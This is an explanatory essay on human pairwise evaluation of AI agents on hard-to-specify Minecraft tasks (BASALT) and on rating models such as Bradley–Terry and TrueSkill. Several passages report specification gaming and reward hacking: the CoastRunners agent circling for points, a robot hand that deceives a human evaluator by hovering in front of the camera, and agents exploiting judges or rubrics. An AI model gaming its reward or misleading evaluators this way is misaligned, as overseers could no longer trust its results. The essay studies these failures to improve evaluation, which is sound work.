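# Side-by-side human evaluation of AI agents on tasks without a reward function

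## Agents, trajectories and tasks that have no reward function

In side-by-side human evaluation, people watch recordings of two AI systems attempting the same task and decide which did better. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into a ranking. Researchers use this method mostly when they cannot write down a formula for success, as with the task "Build a house in the style of this village." Someone who has walked through the village can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one.

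The systems are agents. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps in an environment, which may be a game, a computer desktop or a robot's surroundings. At each step the agent receives an observation, often no more than an image of the screen, and takes an action, and the action affects what it observes next. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a dataset built around the video game Minecraft, write it as a list:

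τ = [s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_N, a_N]

Here s is what the player saw at one step and a is what the player did. In their recordings, a step lasts a twentieth of a second, s is a single frame of video, and a is the keyboard and mouse input. A three-minute attempt has 3,600 steps. Few people could judge an attempt from a list that long, so people watch the frames as a video.

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), another Minecraft test suite, describes evaluation as the search for a function that takes a task description and a trajectory and returns a score. Sometimes that function is easy to write. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent's last message may report a successful booking, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database, which a few lines of code can check. Code that tests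 a task's outcome this way is called a programmatic check.

A reward function is a formula or program that gives a number for how well the agent is doing. It matters most in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by having it try many courses of action and strengthening the ones that scored well. The reward function therefore in effect defines the agent's whole task. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of Minecraft tasks, supplies a success function for each of its 1,581 "programmatic" tasks, which maps the state of the game world at a given moment to 0 or 1. It adds a reward function, which maps the state to any real number, for only a few tasks, because writing a good one by hand takes so much work.

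Obtaining a diamond shovel in Minecraft is a task with a workable reward function. The agent earns points each time it reaches a new stage in the chain of materials and tools that leads to the shovel, and 2,048 points for the shovel itself. The game already tracks the player's inventory, so the scoring code only has to read it.

Fan and colleagues also list 1,560 "creative" tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, for which they give no success function. Current tests of office and coding agents divide tasks in the same way. In *AgencyBench* (2026), code grades objectively verifiable results, such as whether the agent produced a particular file, while a language model grades the look of a game or the layout of a web page. A hard-to-specify task is one that people can recognise as done well or badly, but for which nobody can write an adequate reward function. Some researchers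 call such tasks "fuzzy".

### When the formula and the aim come apart

A designer can nearly always write a reward function for something close to the real aim, but the difference between the two can cause problems. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They were training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

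The trained agent never finished the boat race. It steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still 20 percent higher on average than that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

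The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. It was a reasonable choice because nearly all human players try to finish, so scoring points and racing well usually go together for them. That link failed once training rewarded points alone.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives this kind of failure its usual definition, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. To prevent this, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom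 face, and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions. Krakovna and colleagues add that better training algorithms make the problem worse, since a weak algorithm may never find the loophole that a strong one exploits.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the failure to how training uses the reward function. Training treats the function as the single source of truth about right behaviour in every situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants. Test designers still guard against gaming. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a set of 223 tasks in the 3D-modelling program Blender, hides its scoring rubrics from the agents while they work, to prevent "rubric hacking".

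A check can also fail good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in one benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer would have.

### Four tasks in Minecraft

The recurring example in this field is a set of four Minecraft tasks from the BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions, which Shah, Milani and others ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Minecraft is a game with no fixed goal, in which players dig, build, farm and fight in a generated landscape made of blocks. Researchers still often use it to test agents, as in the *MineExplorer* benchmark (2026). The organizers gave contestants a short English description of each task and a game environment that deliberately had no reward function.

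Contestants could not read the game's internal state, which AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, described as hard-coded facts such as the distance to the nearest tree. An organiser writing a programmatic check would face no such ban, so the fair question about each task is how much of it code could check with full access to the game. The organisers' forms for judges give a rough guide, because they separate factual questions about each player from questions about which player did something better. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains the exact task texts.

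Finding a cave looks like the easiest task to check with code. The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a cave and then press the Escape key, without digging down from the surface. Code could record whether the agent dug and whether it ended the attempt in time, and a programmer with the game's map could probably write an approximate check for the rest. The remaining difficulty is defining "inside a cave", because somebody has to decide whether a shallow overhang, a ravine or a cave mouth counts.

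In the waterfall task, the agent starts in the mountains with a water bucket and some tools. It has five minutes to build "a beautiful waterfall" and move to a spot from which to take a scenic picture of it. The agent takes the picture by pressing Escape, so the last frame of the video is the photograph. (In 2021 it threw a snowball instead.) Code could confirm that the agent emptied the bucket, that the water falls, and perhaps that the waterfall is in view at the end, but it has no obvious way to confirm beauty. Using the judges' answers, Milani and colleagues found that the best entry of 2022 created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to that of human players, but was much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. A check for falling water would have missed most of the difference between the agent and the human players.

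The animal pen task has the longest list of countable requirements. The agent starts in or near a village with fences, gates and food for luring animals, and again has five minutes. The pen must stand next to a house, have a gate, and hold at least two animals of the same kind and none of any other kind. Code could check all of that. But the description also forbids harming the village, and the organisers could only give examples of harm, such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. They also told players that they might need to reshape the ground around a house to fit the pen in. A program would have to distinguish acceptable digging from damage, and the instructions give no criterion for doing so.

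Building a house is the hardest of the four tasks to check, and people took by far the longest over it, about six and a half minutes on average against one minute for the cave. The agent receives building materials suited to several kinds of village. It has twelve minutes to build a new house in the local style, in a suitable place and without harming the village, and then give a short tour by turning around slowly. Code could compare the types of block in the new house with those in its neighbours, but could not check much more, because the organisers wrote that they were more interested in slight deviations that keep the same "style" than in an exact copy. A reward for resemblance to the existing houses would be highest for an exact copy. The judges' form for this task has one factual question, about harm to the village, and seven comparative questions, which cover location, tidiness, choice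 of blocks, match with the village's style, good looks, which structure seemed most like a house, and which player seemed more human.

Proxies are available for all of this, and Milani and colleagues measured some in their recordings of human players. The number of right-clicks roughly tracks the number of blocks placed, and is around 180 in a typical house-building attempt. The number of movement-key presses roughly tracks distance travelled. These counts help a developer spot a broken agent, because an agent that never right-clicks has not built a house. They would be useless as targets, because an agent could click 180 times at a wall, and Milani and colleagues warn against optimising them directly.

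A proxy for success can mislabel attempts even when, as in these recordings, nobody is trying to game it. Milani and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the player ended it by hand, instead of dying or running out of time. Under that rule, 93 percent of the cave attempts succeeded. One of these successes lasted under two seconds and was probably a slip of the finger. In 67 other attempts, the player found a cave but went on exploring without pressing Escape, so the rule could not count them as successes. Milani and colleagues think such cases make up less than one percent of the data.

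### One comparison, as the judge meets it

The judges in 2022 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who had passed a short quiz about Minecraft. Each judge saw a web page with the task description given to the players. Two videos appeared below it, headed "Left Player" and "Right Player". Both came from the same world seed, the number from which the game generates its landscape, so the players started in the same spot with the same surroundings. Otherwise, in a task like finding a cave, one agent might win by starting next to one. The page also offered example videos of good attempts, with reasons why they were good.

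The judge answered the factual and comparative questions for that task, then chose left, right or draw for which player was better overall. This last answer counted for the ranking, and the judge had to justify it in at least 100 characters. Most of the reasons that Milani and colleagues reproduce are plain and specific. One judge of the house task preferred the right-hand player because it managed to build a house at all, but noted that it had used the wrong type of block.

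Another judge, comparing two attempts at the waterfall, complained that the left-hand player could not even climb the mountain. The judge wrote that the right-hand player had not finished the task either, but at least seemed to know how to move around. Choosing the right-hand player is a sensible answer to the question on the form, even though that agent failed the task. A side-by-side comparison shows which of two trajectories is better, but does not by itself show that either is good.

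### Measuring agents and training them

Developers also use human comparisons to train agents, and the judge's work can look identical to evaluation. Evaluation uses the judges' answers to rank finished agents, while training uses them to build a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which of two clips people would prefer by giving each clip a score. The agent is then trained to increase that score.

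Both uses appeared in BASALT. According to AIcrowd's page, people would score the finished agents by comparison, and a separate list of ideas included training on comparisons as an option. Teams could use at most ten hours of live human feedback for training. Outside judges gave the final scores, and the organisers barred contestants from judging in that round. In 2022, Team KAIROS trained a reward model on people's preferences between videos of its agent, and Mechanical Turk workers later compared the finished agent with the other teams' agents.

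Training an agent on comparisons brings back the problem they were meant to avoid, since a reward model is itself a learned reward function. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgments to grasp an object, that instead learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the person watching to be holding it. An accurate reward model may also fail to help. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team, NotYourRL, whose reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks but did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its entry. For lack of time, the team had generated the preferences by rule, for instance always ranking human clips above the agent's, so the result is weak evidence of what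 real human comparisons would have done.

Evaluation puts no such direct pressure on an agent, but it can still influence agents indirectly. During the 2021 competition, teams could submit an agent, see how visitors to the website ranked it, and submit a better one. Shah and colleagues accepted this in their proposal, writing that contestants should optimise for the raters' judgments, whatever the organisers themselves cared about. They added that in a real application somebody would also have to make sure that those judgments reflected real-world value.

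## The argument for asking people to compare

When Shah and colleagues proposed the BASALT competition in 2021, they called the difficulties of human evaluation "an unavoidable evil". They expected human evaluation to cost about $100 per submission and to give slightly different results each time. They chose it because they saw no other way to score the tasks they cared about.

Training treats the reward function as a complete and correct description of the task, so Shah and colleagues wanted researchers to improve other ways for people to convey what they want, such as demonstrating the task or choosing the better of two attempts. To run a competition between these methods, they needed a way to decide whose agent did best.

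Researchers usually tested these methods on games that already had a score, and used that score to judge the agent at the end. Shah and colleagues objected that the design of many such games reveals the aim, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from people. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so even agents trained on curiosity alone score well. In Hopper, where the agent controls a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward whatever it did still earned 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score, because the points mostly come from not falling over. They wanted an open world with many possible aims, and tasks with no reward function.

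They had picked these tasks because nobody could write a formal specification for them, which meant there was no score to consult. They reasoned that any measure other than human judgment would probably need such a specification, so people would have to judge the agents.

Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, made a stronger claim in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He argued that a benchmark for tasks without reward functions cannot have an automated evaluation, because somebody could turn that evaluation into a reward function. The proposal's claim is about what people are able to write down, but Shah's depends on what contestants could do with an automated evaluation, so it holds only if they have access to it.

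### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Milani and colleagues ask how a judge giving each video a mark out of ten would score an agent that only partly completes the task, and how to keep marks comparable between agents. If an agent builds four walls out of the right wood but no roof, one judge might give it 6 because most of a house is there, and another might give it 2 because nobody could live in it. Neither is wrong, since nobody has defined a 6. But if asked to compare that video with one of an agent that dug a hole and stopped, both judges will pick the walls.

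The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to measure quality without any marks. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he considered items such as handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Each time a person looks at a specimen, it gives an impression of some degree of excellence, and the impression varies from one look to the next. If two specimens are close in quality, this variation often reverses the verdict, and if they are far apart it rarely does. The share of judgments in favour of one specimen therefore indicates how far apart the two are. In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that impressions of every specimen vary equally,

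S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and x₁₂ is the share of judgments for specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. If 84 percent of judgments favour specimen 1, x₁₂ is about 1 and the specimens lie about 1.4 units apart. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Thurstone later wrote, in *The Measurement of Value*, that the unit was "frankly subjective", but that the method still allowed checks of internal consistency. For example, the distances from A to B and from B to C predict how often people will prefer A to C.

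Thurstone also noticed that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens. Much of that generosity cancels out when the judge compares the two, but not when the judge marks them on different days. Thurstone described an opposite effect too, in which a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, though he expected this to be slight for items as complex as handwriting. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), rating scales can vary substantially between people, even after careful training, and for the same person from day to day.

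Examiners took up the idea for school essays. *Let's stop marking exams* (2004), a paper on exam-board practice, argues that measurement need not start from scores. Comparison appeals to examiners partly because a harsh examiner and a lenient one can still agree on which essay is better. Advocates also say that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but the support for that is thinner. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) traces the claim to a few citations, mostly of Thurstone and of the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but he added that they are "little better than ordinal", meaning they give an order and not much more.

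Better evidence comes from seven experiments on Mechanical Turk by Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (this is Nihar Shah, not the Rohin Shah of BASALT). They wanted to test a tempting argument for scoring. Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by seeing which is higher, so scores ought to contain at least as much information. In each experiment they randomly assigned 100 workers to answer the same questions either with numbers or by choosing the larger of two. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. These are the figures from the fuller version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015):

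| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
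| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image-search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and more accurate in six, so people do not seem to compare by scoring each item in their heads and subtracting. But several of the accuracy gaps are only two or three points and could easily be chance. The last two tasks have no right answer, so "errors" there means disagreement between workers. Judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is probably the closest of the seven to judging a Minecraft house, and comparing did slightly worse on it. (In the 2014 figures, comparing did slightly better, with an error rate of 29 percent against 31.) For matters of taste, the experiments show that comparing saves time, but not whether it reduces noise.

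A single comparison also carries less information than a score out of 100, so it has to be less noisy to be worth using. Shah, Parekh and colleagues worked out the trade-off for n judgments spread evenly over d items. If judges give scores, and σ_c is the typical error of one score, the average squared error per item is

σ_c² × d / n

because each item receives n/d scores. If judges compare, the error is σ² × d / n times a constant, where σ is the noise in a comparison. The constant depends on how widely the items differ in quality, and the study pins it down only within broad limits. Since d and n enter both expressions in the same way, collecting more judgments does not change which method is better. The practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise. Nobody can do that for a village house, although a researcher could still measure how often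 judges agree under each method.

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) studied computer-generated gestures, which is closer to evaluating agent videos because participants also judged recorded movement. Comparisons took 25 seconds on average and ratings took 31, a difference that would matter only to someone making a hundred or more judgments. Comparing also looked somewhat more reliable, but the two methods gave broadly similar results. Agent videos are much longer than these clips or Thurstone's handwriting samples. The assessment researcher Bramley pointed out in 2007 that people can take in two short items together but may have to judge a long one against their memory of the other. They might then fall back on a private standard, which comparison should make unnecessary. This seems likely with a pair of twelve-minute house-building videos.

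Automated judges also seem to do better when they compare. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models gave the same verdict 88 percent of the time when comparing replies directly and 75 percent when scoring them separately. In a similar test on a news dataset in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), comparing brought two models zero to four percentage points closer to human ratings.

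### Four admitted drawbacks

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues listed four problems with their method and answered each. One is that the evaluation can't be replicated exactly, because different people will not judge the same videos identically. They replied that a rerun should still give similar results, and that other researchers can regenerate the videos if they can repeat the training. A related problem is variance, since single judgments are noisy. They planned to reduce it by showing judges example videos beforehand and collecting enough comparisons for the noise to average out. Both replies are sound, but they depend on having the money for enough judges.

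A team also cannot tell from a low score what its agent did wrong, so the judges' forms ask about specific features of each attempt. Shah and colleagues conceded that these questions help only partly, since a judge may be reacting to something that nobody thought to ask about. In 2022 the answers were still useful. They suggested that the best entry on the cave task could reach areas likely to have caves but probably failed to recognise a cave when it got there.

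The remaining problem is bias. Judges may overlook important flaws or give weight to irrelevant details. Shah and colleagues replied that contestants need only please the raters, though real applications demand more. That keeps the contest fair, but it does not show whether the winning agent builds good houses. Hiring more judges does not help either, because if most people prefer a house that looks impressive from the front but has no door, more comparisons only make that result more certain.

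Some advocates of comparison in exams have treated agreement among many judges as the best available evidence that a verdict is valid. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* challenges this with Laming's view that people with no objective basis for a comparison can be swayed by the slightest suggestion from others. Judges swayed by the same suggestion will agree even if it is a bad one.

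### Does every other measure need a specification?

The claim that any measure except human judgment needs a formal specification was already doubtful in 2021. Shah and colleagues themselves cited a project that trained a system to summarise articles partly from people's comparisons of summaries. A reward model learned from such comparisons is a measure without a formal specification, but learning it took a large number of human judgments about that task.

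Today a developer can skip that step. A model that accepts text and video can read the same paragraph of instructions as a human judge, watch both attempts and pick one. Such a model is neither a person nor a formal specification, so the premise no longer holds as Shah and colleagues stated it. How often these models agree with people varies a good deal from task to task.

Somebody still has to check whether the model's standard is the right one. If it consistently prefers houses with more windows, that might be good taste or a quirk of its training. Asking a second model doesn't settle this, because its standard is open to the same doubt. A good house in the style of a village is roughly one that people who know the village would accept, so people have to do the final check. Given the problem of bias, they may not be the cheapest people to hire, since a paid rater's view of a house may itself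 need checking against the view of whoever will use it.

Checking a sample of the model's verdicts is less work for people than ranking every agent by hand. They would have to repeat the check when new agents do things that the sample did not include. Milani and colleagues took a similar position in 2023. They released their 3,049 human comparisons partly so that others could build automated judges for quick feedback during development, but their benchmark rules still require people for the final evaluation.

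Rohin Shah's stronger claim has held up better. A developer can use an automated judge as a reward function, but the agent may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A careful developer would therefore keep the judge that does the final evaluation out of training. Agents could in principle learn to exploit human judges too, but human judges are too slow and expensive to train against directly for long.

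### Changing the task so that code can check it

A researcher who trusts neither paid raters nor automated judges can replace the hard-to-specify task with one that code can check. For example, filling a chest with gold in Minecraft is difficult and takes long planning, but a program can count the gold. The check gives the same result on every run, costs almost nothing, and provides an exact reason for any failure, which removes three of the four drawbacks. It may still be biased, in that it measures the wrong thing, but anyone can see this by reading the code, whereas a rater's bias is hidden. If the aim is to learn whether agents can plan, navigate and use tools, asking people which agent made the better-looking waterfall seems to add little.

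A reader of the newsletter suggested splitting the tasks into parts, with code checking parts such as finding water and people judging the beauty of the waterfall. An organiser agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, and that the organisers could have used the game's internal state for automated scoring without giving anyone a reward function, because contestants could not read that state. This is a gap in the newsletter's argument, since contestants cannot train on a measure they cannot access. The organisers considered such tasks but "didn't think of tasks we liked as much".

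The preference for human comparison is defensible because a person who wants a house in the style of the village gains nothing from an agent's skill at filling chests. Outside a game, code usually has no internal state to read. Splitting a task into parts also tends to favour the parts that code can measure, such as the falling water in the waterfall task.

The organisers also chose tasks that they expected to be hard to solve with hand-written rules. In the forum discussion of their announcement, *BASALT*, a critic thought that the tasks might be simple enough for such rules, and that one could build even the waterfall agent without machine learning, given a massive amount of work. An organiser replied that they had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks for this reason, and expected rules to fail on the rest unless somebody put in more effort than learning would take. In 2022 the winning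 team, GoUp, relied on people to break each task into a fixed sequence of steps, and used computer vision to spot the goal. It beat every other entry, but its normalised rating was 0.73, against 2.17 and 2.43 for the two human players.

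## How comparisons become a ranking

GoUp's score of 0.73 and the human players' scores of 2.17 and 2.43 were calculated from answers of left, right or draw on a form. Counting each agent's wins is enough to rank the agents if every agent meets every other equally often. Otherwise, an agent that mostly met weak opponents will win more often than an equally good agent that met strong ones. A rating model corrects for this by estimating one score per agent from all the comparisons together. Researchers mostly use Bradley–Terry, Elo and TrueSkill.

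### Bradley–Terry and Elo

The Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, assumes that the chance of one agent beating another depends only on their two scores. If A has score a and B has score b,

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. The usual ways of fixing the scale are to make all the scores sum to zero or to set one agent's score to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

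Suppose judges prefer A to B in 30 matches out of 40, and B to C in 20 out of 30. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. In this model odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time, even if no judge has compared them. If judges have also compared A with C, the three results will rarely be exactly consistent, so a computer searches for the scores that make all the votes most probable.

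Agents can be placed in one ranking only if a chain of matches links every agent to every other. Two groups that never meet can't be ranked together. If an agent has won all its matches, the votes set no upper limit on its score. The usual remedy is a small penalty on extreme scores, called regularisation. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform where users compare agents that operate a computer, uses regularisation to fit its ratings.

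Leaderboards often print Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(exp(a)) + 1000

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. More generally, an agent that leads another by D points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their matches. In the example above, A is 191 points ahead of B.

Arpad Elo's own system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970, adjusts both players' ratings after each game instead of fitting all the games at once. An unexpected result moves the ratings further. With the step size that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, call good and stable for chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent gains about 9 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. The paper also notes that Elo's original version, which uses the normal curve, corresponds to the simplest case of Thurstone's law, while the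 version with the slightly different logistic curve corresponds to Bradley–Terry.

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that updating ratings after each game makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Later games get more weight, which suits chess players because their skill changes. A single Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes is better for finished agents, whose skill stays the same. The "Elo" ratings of Wang and colleagues come from such a fit, converted to the chess scale.

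### TrueSkill, one match at a time

Herbrich and two colleagues at Microsoft designed TrueSkill to match players on Xbox Live, an online gaming service. It describes its estimate of each player's skill with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty. In each match, a player's performance varies randomly around their skill with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins. New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.33), and β defaults to half of that starting σ, about 4.17. According to the documentation of the Python library trueskill, a player whose skill is one β higher than an opponent's wins about 76 percent of the time.

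Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo for BASALT partly because it reports uncertainty, which lets a new agent's rating change quickly while an established agent's barely moves. They also note that TrueSkill can handle comparisons of more than two agents at once. Its uncertainty estimates are less of an advantage once all the votes have been collected, because a researcher can refit Bradley–Terry on many random resamplings of the votes and see how much the scores vary. Wang and colleagues do this with 1,000 resamplings. TrueSkill is most useful while votes are still arriving and somebody has to decide which match to show next.

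*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the update for a match between two players without draws. It first calculates

c = √(2β² + σ_winner² + σ_loser²)

t = (μ_winner − μ_loser) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t)

w = v × (v + t)

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. The winner's mean rises and the loser's falls by v × σ²/c, using each player's own σ. Each player's variance, σ², shrinks to σ² × (1 − w × σ²/c²).

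For two new agents the steps are:

- β² is 17.36 and each σ² is 69.44, so c² = 2 × 17.36 + 2 × 69.44 = 173.61 and c = 13.18.
- The means are equal, so t = 0. Then v = 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798 and w = 0.798² = 0.637.
- Each mean moves by 0.798 × 69.44 / 13.18 = 4.2. The winner goes to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8.
- Each variance becomes 69.44 × (1 − 0.637 × 0.4) = 51.76, so both uncertainties fall to 7.19.

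The losing agent then wins a rematch. This result is unexpected (t = −0.72), so each mean moves by 5.7 points. The loser of the first match ends on 26.5 and its winner on 23.5, although Bradley–Terry would rate them equal because each has won once. The gap exists only because TrueSkill approximates the updated skill distributions after each match before processing the next. It matters less as matches accumulate, but a careful researcher would still shuffle the order and check that the ranking holds.

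Xbox Live ranked players on its public leaderboards by μ − 3σ, a deliberately conservative estimate of skill. A new player starts at 0, and the winner of the first match above would have 7.6. Wang and colleagues similarly rank agents by the lower end of the interval around each rating. An agent with few votes has a wide interval, so it is unlikely to lead until it has more votes.

### How many votes separate two agents

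Wang and colleagues rate their first-placed agent at 1167, the second at 1140 and the fourth at 1064. The formula converts these leads into a 54 percent chance that the first agent beats the second and a 64 percent chance that it beats the fourth.

Suppose a researcher wants to confirm the order of two such agents by showing judges nothing but matches between them. The usual standard accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference between equal agents, and asks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If the better agent's true win rate is p, the number of decisive votes (those that are not draws) is about

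n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two percentages. For the first and fourth agents, p − 0.5 is 0.144, and n is about 95. For the first and second it is 0.0388, and n is about 1,300.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 30 |
| 103 | 64% | 95 |
| 50 | 57% | 385 |
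| 27 | 54% | 1,300 |

Halving one agent's lead over another roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. A few hundred votes can therefore separate good agents from bad ones, but usually cannot show which of the best two is better.

These figures make some of the statistical claims for Computer Agent Arena look optimistic. Wang and colleagues say that typical data, with more than 200 votes per pair of agents, give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a 50-point difference, but by the formula above that would take more than 500 decisive votes. Their 2,201 votes cover 66 possible pairs of agents, or about 33 votes per pair. Bradley–Terry also uses indirect evidence, since matches against a third agent help compare the other two. Even so, a rough calculation from the published ratings and vote counts gives each of the top two ratings a standard error of at least 13 points.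 The ratings are only 27 points apart, so their 95 percent intervals should overlap, yet Wang and colleagues report that they do not.

### Choosing the matches and the worlds

Judges' time is expensive, so it matters which pairs they see. In their *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) planned to select the matches they expected to be most informative and to continue until the ranking was reasonably stable. A match with a predictable result adds little information. If the winner of the first match in the TrueSkill example had also won the rematch, the means would have moved by 1.8 points instead of 5.7.

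Microsoft Research explains that putting n players in order takes log₂(n!) bits of information, and that a match without draws yields at most one bit. For the 17 agents in the 2022 BASALT data, the minimum is therefore 49 matches. The organisers collected about 760 per task, some 15 times as many. Much of the difference is unavoidable because the better agent does not always win. Microsoft Research estimates that this alone can remove up to 75 percent of the information in a match.

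A match can be hard to predict because the two agents are equally good or because nobody knows yet how good they are, and the second kind of match is more informative for ranking. One match between two new agents cuts the variance of each rating by 25 percent. On TrueSkill's default scale, a match between two agents with equal means and uncertainties of 0.7, the typical value at the end of BASALT 2021, cuts it by less than 1 percent. Herbrich and colleagues' argument that the closest matches are the most informative, as well as fun for players, is therefore only partly right for agents. TrueSkill's formula for match quality, which is based on the chance of a draw, scores the match between new agents at 0.45 and the other at 0.99. A researcher should ignore that formula and assign judges to the uncertain agents. Wang and colleagues do something similar by showing newly added agents more often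 for a while.

Both agents in a BASALT match start in the same world, which keeps the match fair and reduces the number of votes needed. If they started in different worlds, luck in the starting point would add noise to every vote, and judges would have to watch more matches to average it out.

The 2022 benchmark has only 11 test worlds per task. If each agent has one video per world, two agents can be compared on only 11 pairs of videos. Collecting 1,300 votes on those pairs would show precisely which videos people prefer, but would give much less evidence about which agent would do better in a new world. To tell apart two agents of similar skill, researchers need more worlds as well as more votes.

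### Draws

About a third of the votes on Computer Agent Arena are draws, including those where the user thought both agents were bad. In BASALT, the share was 80 percent in 2021 and 27 to 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task.

Bradley–Terry has no place for a draw. The common solution is to count it as half a win for each side, which is one of two methods in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026). The other is a model by Davidson that gives draws a probability of their own. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a similar model by Rao and Kupper. If A and B have strengths π_A and π_B, then

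P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + ν × π_B)

The number ν sets how common draws are. At ν = 1 there are no draws, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. At ν = 2, two equal agents each win a third of their matches and draw the rest. Researchers estimate ν and the agents' strengths together from the votes.

How draws are counted changes what a rating means. If a third of the votes are draws and count as half-wins, an expected score of 64 percent corresponds to roughly 48 wins, 19 losses and 33 draws in 100 matches. The better agent then wins about 72 percent of the decisive votes, and confirming its lead would take about 65 votes, including draws, instead of 95 decisive votes. The 54 percent pair would need about 870 votes, still far more than any pair of agents received.

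In TrueSkill, a match is a draw when the two performances differ by less than a set margin. Herbrich and colleagues calculate the margin from the share of matches that end in draws. At the default β, a share of one third gives a margin of 2.5 points and a share of 80 percent gives 7.6. If two new agents draw under the narrower margin, their means stay at 25 and their uncertainties fall to 6.5. Their uncertainties fall less after a win, because a win shows only which agent is ahead, while a draw places the two close together.

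That reasoning fails if the judge chose "draw" because both attempts were hopeless. Two agents that never leave the starting point tie in every match, and the model counts these ties as good evidence that their skills are equal. They may be equal on this task, but the judges can't tell which one is closer to building a house. Recording "both good" and "both bad" separately, as the form on Computer Agent Arena allows, at least shows how often draws are of this kind.

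### Averaging over four tasks

BASALT calculates a separate TrueSkill rating for each task, because an agent may be good at finding caves and useless at building. The organisers then need one overall number to award the prizes. Shah and colleagues describe how they did it in 2021:

normalised score = (x − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1)

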